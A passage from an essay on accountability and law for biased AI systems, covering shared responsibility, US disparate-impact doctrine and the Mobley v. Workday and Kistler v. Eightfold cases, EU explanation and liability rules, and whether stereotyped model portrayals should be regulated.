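The main objection to shared responsibility is that it may let powerful actors avoid blame. A developer could announce that "we all have a part to play in fair representation" and change nothing. Thompson similarly argues that if everyone in an organisation is responsible, nobody is likely to act. In the foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who neglect such a responsibility must eventually be guilty of neglecting it, because otherwise they could put it off for ever.

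Nussbaum is right about this, and her objection is serious if Young's account is the only account of responsibility we use. But Young meant it to supplement ordinary blame. A developer can deserve blame for skipping an obvious test and also share responsibility for the state of the text its model learns from. The danger is that the developer will talk only about the shared responsibility to avoid the blame.

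Thompson's remedy would make Young's account harder to abuse. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor an organisation's structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the next failure. They should be both independent and knowledgeable, but Thompson acknowledges that these requirements conflict, because people often learn how an organisation works by becoming close to those inside it.

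The app company could pay a small group that includes Nigerian teachers to read a sample of stories whenever the model changes, and give the group the right to publish its findings. The company would also need to name a manager with the authority to withdraw the feature. If the next version again placed every Nigerian family in the same room and the group reported it, that manager would have to explain why the stories were still on sale.

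## Whom does the law hold liable?

The manager in that example is accountable only because the app company chose to appoint one. A court can require an unwilling company to answer questions and pay damages. But claimants normally have to prove what caused their loss, and nobody can reliably trace a cultural pattern to its origin in training. Part of discrimination law avoids this problem because a claimant has to show that a practice disadvantages a group, but not how it came to do so.

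### Proving a disadvantage

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A claim of *disparate treatment* requires proof that someone discriminated on purpose, which is rarely true of a company whose software learned its biases from web pages. A claim of *disparate impact* covers a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a company that required a diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them did well. Congress wrote disparate impact claims into the statute in 1991.

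The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If a screening tool passes 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the calculation is:

selection rate, White applicants = 60 / 100 = 0.60
selection rate, Black applicants = 40 / 100 = 0.40
ratio = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

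The ratio is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact, but the 0.8 threshold is only a rule of thumb. If the tool had passed six of ten White applicants and four of ten Black applicants, the ratio would be the same, but chance often produces such a gap in groups that small. With 100 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, chance would produce it only about 0.5% of the time.

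The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points between groups in their hiring tests. A 12-point gap would fail the rule if the selection rates were 50% and 38% (a ratio of 0.76), but pass if they were 90% and 78% (0.87). A court can still consider a disparity that passes the rule.

The claimant must also show that the practice caused the disparity. This is much easier than explaining the model, because the claimant only has to link the disparity to the employer's use of the tool. It does not matter whether the tool learned to mark down foreign surnames from web text or from raters. If the claimant shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute allows the court to treat the whole process as one practice.

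No American law protects a formal tone or fluent English as such, but if a model scores applicants higher for these traits and so rejects far more immigrants from some countries, those immigrants may have a claim based on national origin.

### The employer's defence

An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

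| Question | Who must prove it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice disadvantage a group? | Applicant | Results for many applicants |
| Is it job-related and necessary? | Employer | Scores compared with the demands of the job or with later performance |
| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Applicant | Usually tests of other versions of the tool |

Employers can answer the second question without understanding the model, by checking whether people with high scores later do better work. This evidence is limited because employers have performance records only for people they hired. Also, if managers underrate employees with foreign accents, a model that gives those employees unfairly low scores will appear to predict performance well.

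Opacity causes more trouble with the third question. Yahia and colleagues found that a model's biases vary with the random seed, so a vendor could train ten versions of a screening tool and, among those that predict performance equally well, keep the one with the smallest disparity. It could also try editing the model's internal states, as Karvonen and Marks did to nearly close the gaps in hiring. But an applicant would need the vendor's model and data to prove that either method would work.

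Title VII also limits such alternatives. It forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different pass marks because of race or sex, so adding ten points for every Black applicant would be illegal. Preventing the model from using what a name suggests about race is much easier to defend, because everyone's application then goes through the same process. But courts have not settled how far a developer may use race in building such a correction.

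### Suing the company that made the software

The best-known test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, and a graduate of Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

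The court dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to try again. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), the court found that one man's experience did not show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear whose use of the tools was discriminatory.

The amended complaint was more successful. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted that a software vendor can be liable. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of their job to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting.

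She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do more than apply the employer's criteria, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is a legal version of the problem of many hands, and the agency theory avoids it by making the vendor responsible for the task it took on.

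Mobley lost on two other points. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley found the jobs himself. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. A developer that has read the research on bias and does nothing may deserve blame, but under American law this alone does not make the discrimination intentional.

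At this stage, the court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. It inferred a causal link from the number of rejections, their timing and published research on biased algorithms. That research will be of little use at trial. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, for instance, language models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, including Morehouse. The tests didn't cover Workday's tools, so they don't clear the company, but they show why Mobley needs evidence about the actual product.

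#### Who controls an agent that nobody understands

An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that Workday can still count as their agent. Under the common law, a principal must have the right to control its agent but need not use it, and the agent can exercise professional judgement that the principal cannot direct. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract.

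This reasoning is persuasive for a vendor that works for particular employers, but it is less clear how it would apply to the developer of a general-purpose language model. If a screening company builds its product on a rented model, the employer has delegated hiring to the screening company and may not know the developer exists. If a manager pastes 200 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot does more than a spreadsheet, but its developer never agreed to screen applicants for that employer. The Workday ruling doesn't decide either case.

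#### The rulings since 2024

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of a nationwide group. Members must be at least 40, have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and have been denied a recommendation. Workday said the platform had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, which according to Chang may make this the largest group of its kind.

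Certification only lets the court notify people so that they can join, and it requires a low standard of proof. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence. Lin held only that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over forty, has the same answer for everyone in the group.

Workday also argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts agree, but HR Dive reported that Lin rejected the argument in 2026. On 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's chronology, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

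On 22 June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's attempt to exclude claims under California's discrimination law over its screening of people outside the state, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters, so the law can apply even if the applicant and the job are both outside California. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin also held that Workday is directly liable for its own conduct under this law, and that the claim does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

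The same ruling allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. The plaintiffs allege that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so the dismissal was not a judgment on its merits.

No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Mobley and the other plaintiffs still have to prove that the tools disadvantage the groups in question, and that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Workday told Reuters that its tools do not make hiring decisions and consider only qualifications, not protected traits. Its customers can turn the matching feature off or ignore its ratings.

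#### Where the evidence is

Much of the evidence that would settle the main question already exists, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for data from Workday's own bias tests. She ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose that protection by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

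The plaintiffs also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler held that Workday had no legal right to demand those records from its customers. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to hand over the demographic reports it files as an employer, since it uses its own tools to hire.

The four-fifths calculation takes a minute once somebody has the numbers. The obstacle is the secrecy that Burrell described, here legally protected, and not the difficulty of interpreting a neural network. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. That is sound advice for a defendant, but it lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people the testing is meant to protect.

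### Treating a score as a report on a person

Applicants who can't prove bias may still be able to demand the record an employer used to judge them. In 2026, two job applicants in California brought *Kistler v. Eightfold* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Congress passed this law mainly to regulate companies that compile files on people's finances and character, but it also covers reports that employers use in hiring.

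Eightfold's software ranks candidates with a "Match Score". ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs want the court to treat this score as a consumer report. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports their allegation that the company compiled data on them without the necessary disclosures or consent. The company also allegedly labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before any human had read their applications.

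If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain the report and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to show people their files on request, take reasonable steps to keep the files accurate and investigate complaints about errors. Applicants would have these rights without having to show a disparity or belong to a protected group.

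MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's reply that it is not a consumer reporting agency, because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants themselves provide. That description seems to fit software that only scores an uploaded résumé, but if Eightfold adds information from other sources to build a profile, it looks much more like a credit bureau.

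Even a complete victory in Kistler would give applicants limited help with a cultural pattern. An applicant could have missing years of experience added to the file, but it is hard to know how they would prove that "introvert" is inaccurate, or discover from a score of 2 out of 5 that the model gives lower scores to people who write in a certain dialect. But a large collection of such files could reveal the pattern, so Kistler's approach could give applicants some of the data that Mobley's approach requires.

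### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has turned against disparate impact, the doctrine on which Mobley relies. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took down its guidance on AI in hiring. An executive order in April required federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds.

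On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department went further, announcing an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes passages in which the office treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". On this view, an employer should be liable only if the disparity strongly suggests that the employer discriminated on purpose.

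The worry about pressure has some merit. An employer that fears the four-fifths rule can protect itself by quietly hiring to a quota, and some probably do. But the proposed change would make the doctrine nearly useless against AI, because a model can reject twice as many applicants from one group without anyone intending it, and Lin has already dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. The 1991 statute also does not require proof of intent for disparate impact.

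The opinion does not change that statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private and state-law claims remain. Chang makes the same point about the agency theory, which rests on the words "any agent" and the common law, not on the EEOC's guidance. However, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC's new enforcement plan prioritizes disparate-treatment claims. An applicant who suspects a model can therefore no longer count on a federal agency to use its investigative powers to get the numbers.

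The four-fifths rule may also lose its official status. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. Courts could still use the calculation, but employers would lose federal instructions on how to show that a test is job-related.

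Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. This could do more damage than any single lost lawsuit, because if companies stop testing, neither they nor anyone else will know whether their models are biased.

#### What the states have done

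Several states have moved the other way. New York and New Jersey recently adopted their own protections against disparate impact, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, and it specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

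California's regulations of October 2025 address the incentive not to test systems for bias. They allow a court to consider whether a company tested its system, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. A company that wants credit for its tests will generally have to disclose them, so it can't easily rely on the results while keeping them privileged. Together with the June ruling against Workday, the regulations give California considerable influence over screening software used elsewhere. An applicant in a state without such rules may still have no equivalent claim if the vendor is based in Texas, for example.

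### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

European law gives people more rights to ask questions. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets someone subject to a significant automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A company must provide such an explanation even if its system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would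 have changed the result.

If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the interest in disclosure. Austria could not let companies withhold the explanation in every case involving a trade secret.

The suggestion about different data resembles the altered-input test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which works even on a model that nobody understands. But the suggestion lets the company choose which inputs to vary. An employer could truthfully tell an applicant that two more years of experience would have changed the decision, without ever testing whether a different surname would also have changed it.

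This right covers only fully automated decisions, so an employer might try to avoid it by having a person click "reject". The court partly closed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. European law thus applies to the maker of a score, much as the agency theory applies to Workday.

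#### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and suited to the place where the system will operate. To check for bias, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if strictly necessary.

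These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. They concern how the developer prepared the system, so a regulator can enforce them without tracing any output to its source. But fines go to the state, and the Act gives the rejected applicant no compensation.

Article 86 of the Act gives that applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a human made the final choice. Article 86 kept its original start date of August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring software as high-risk have been postponed. An employer can therefore argue that the right does not cover hiring software until December 2027.

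### Who has to prove what in Europe

An explanation is useful mainly as evidence for a claim. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which is broadly similar to disparate impact. Its rules on proof suit opaque systems better than the American rules do, because once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

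In 1989, the Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Because of individual supplements, women there earned on average almost 7% less than men in the same pay grades, and employees could not find out how the company calculated the supplements. The court held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women on average earn less, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. An employer that can't explain its own screening model could face the same burden of proof.

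Unlike most job applicants, the women at Danfoss could compare their pay with that of their colleagues. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, applied twice for the same job, and the company rejected her both times without an interview. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else or why, but that its refusal to tell her anything could count as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. This helps applicants a little, but a court may require more evidence than the refusal, and a single applicant has no selection rates to show.

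#### Two directives on liability

A law that the EU abandoned would have addressed the problem more directly. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what it would cover. A court would have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved the fault, such as a failure to check the training data as the law required.
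2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The claimant would thus not have had to show how bad data led to a bad decision, the step that attribution methods handle poorly. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did.

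The new Product Liability Directive is still in force, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if nobody was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which may include the developer of a model inside someone else's app. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

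The directive also eases the burden of proof. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If this is excessively difficult despite any disclosure of evidence, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The recitals, which guide interpretation, give machine learning as an example of such complexity and add that claimants need not explain what makes an AI system hard to understand. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption.

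Suppose a diabetes app doesn't recognise makloube as food, a mistake like the one Naous and Xu found in Arabic, and therefore recommends too little insulin. A user who falls ill could benefit from the presumption without knowing whether the tokeniser or the training text was responsible. The same person would get nothing under the directive if the app's maker used a biased model to reject their job application. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. According to its recitals, discrimination does not by itself trigger liability.

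The EU has made it easier to prove claims for physical harm caused by an opaque model, but victims of discrimination depend on equality law, which was not designed for software that passes through a chain of companies. Equality law can shift the burden of proof to an employer, but it is much less clear whether it can shift the burden to the developer of the employer's software.

### Portrayals that break no law

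The girl who reads the school app's stories about poor Nigerian families has not lost a job or been injured, so she would have a hard time suing anyone.

Defamation law protects identifiable people from false statements, and the stories aren't about her. Even an identifiable person may lose. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him, and he lost in 2025. Laws against hate speech cover incitement to hatred or violence, and a sympathetic story about a poor family plainly doesn't incite either. The EU's law on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising. European law also forbids racial harassment in education, but only when the conduct both violates someone's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment, so a claim based on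 a few stereotyped stories would probably fail.

The AI Act's duties to check data for bias wouldn't help her either, because an app that writes stories is not a high-risk system. Saudis who lost modelling work because of a biased photo ranking would not be much better off, since most of the rules described here would apply only if the agency treated them as job applicants or contractors. The law protects members of a small ethnic group even less when an image generator leaves them out altogether, and they may not even know that anyone has asked for a picture of them.

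#### For and against extending the law

Supporters of new rules can point out that one popular model may write stories for thousands of schools, whereas a single author's stereotypes compete with those of other authors. Commercial pressure may not correct a model's stereotypes, because the people it portrays badly are often a small share of its customers. Testing a model also costs little compared with training it.

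British advertising rules offer a precedent for regulating stereotypes. Since 2019, they have banned gender stereotypes likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. The regulator soon applied the ban to a cream cheese advertisement in which two fathers were too distracted by food to notice a conveyor belt carrying their babies away. Many people thought the ruling was silly, which suggests that judging stereotypes case by case can lead to disputed rulings.

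The main objection to a rule about models' output concerns freedom of expression. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent the government from penalising a human author for a story that is merely stereotyped. Courts have not settled whether it protects a model's output in the same way. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But a rule about output would also affect people who use models to write, such as a novelist who may have good reasons to write about a poor family in Lagos.

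A government that can penalise biased portrayals can also decide which portrayals count as unbiased. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief and nationality. The same article requires output to uphold "core socialist values". Waight and colleagues have shown that models readily absorb state-controlled news. A state that could also punish developers for portrayals it disliked would have a second way to influence what models produce.

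The violation is also hard to define. A court can count how many applicants got interviews, and equal treatment is a plausible starting point. There is no agreed number for portrayals. The Nigerian families in the stories should presumably not all be poor, but a judge has no obvious way to choose between 30% and 60%. Developers who fear penalties may overcorrect. Google did so even without such a law when its Gemini chatbot depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian, and in February 2024 the company stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people.

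These objections are strong against awarding damages for individual stories or setting quotas for portrayals, but much weaker against a duty to test. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, without specifying what each post may contain. A similar rule for widely used models could require developers to measure how the models portray different nationalities, state the standard they used and publish the results. Developers would be penalized for failing to test or for hiding the results.

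Developers could then choose a standard that makes their models look good. A developer that compared its model's stories with English-language web text could report that the Nigerian families in them were no poorer than those in the source material. But publishing the standard would let Nigerian readers, rival developers and schools object to it. At present, the girl's parents would have to generate the stories and count the families themselves.
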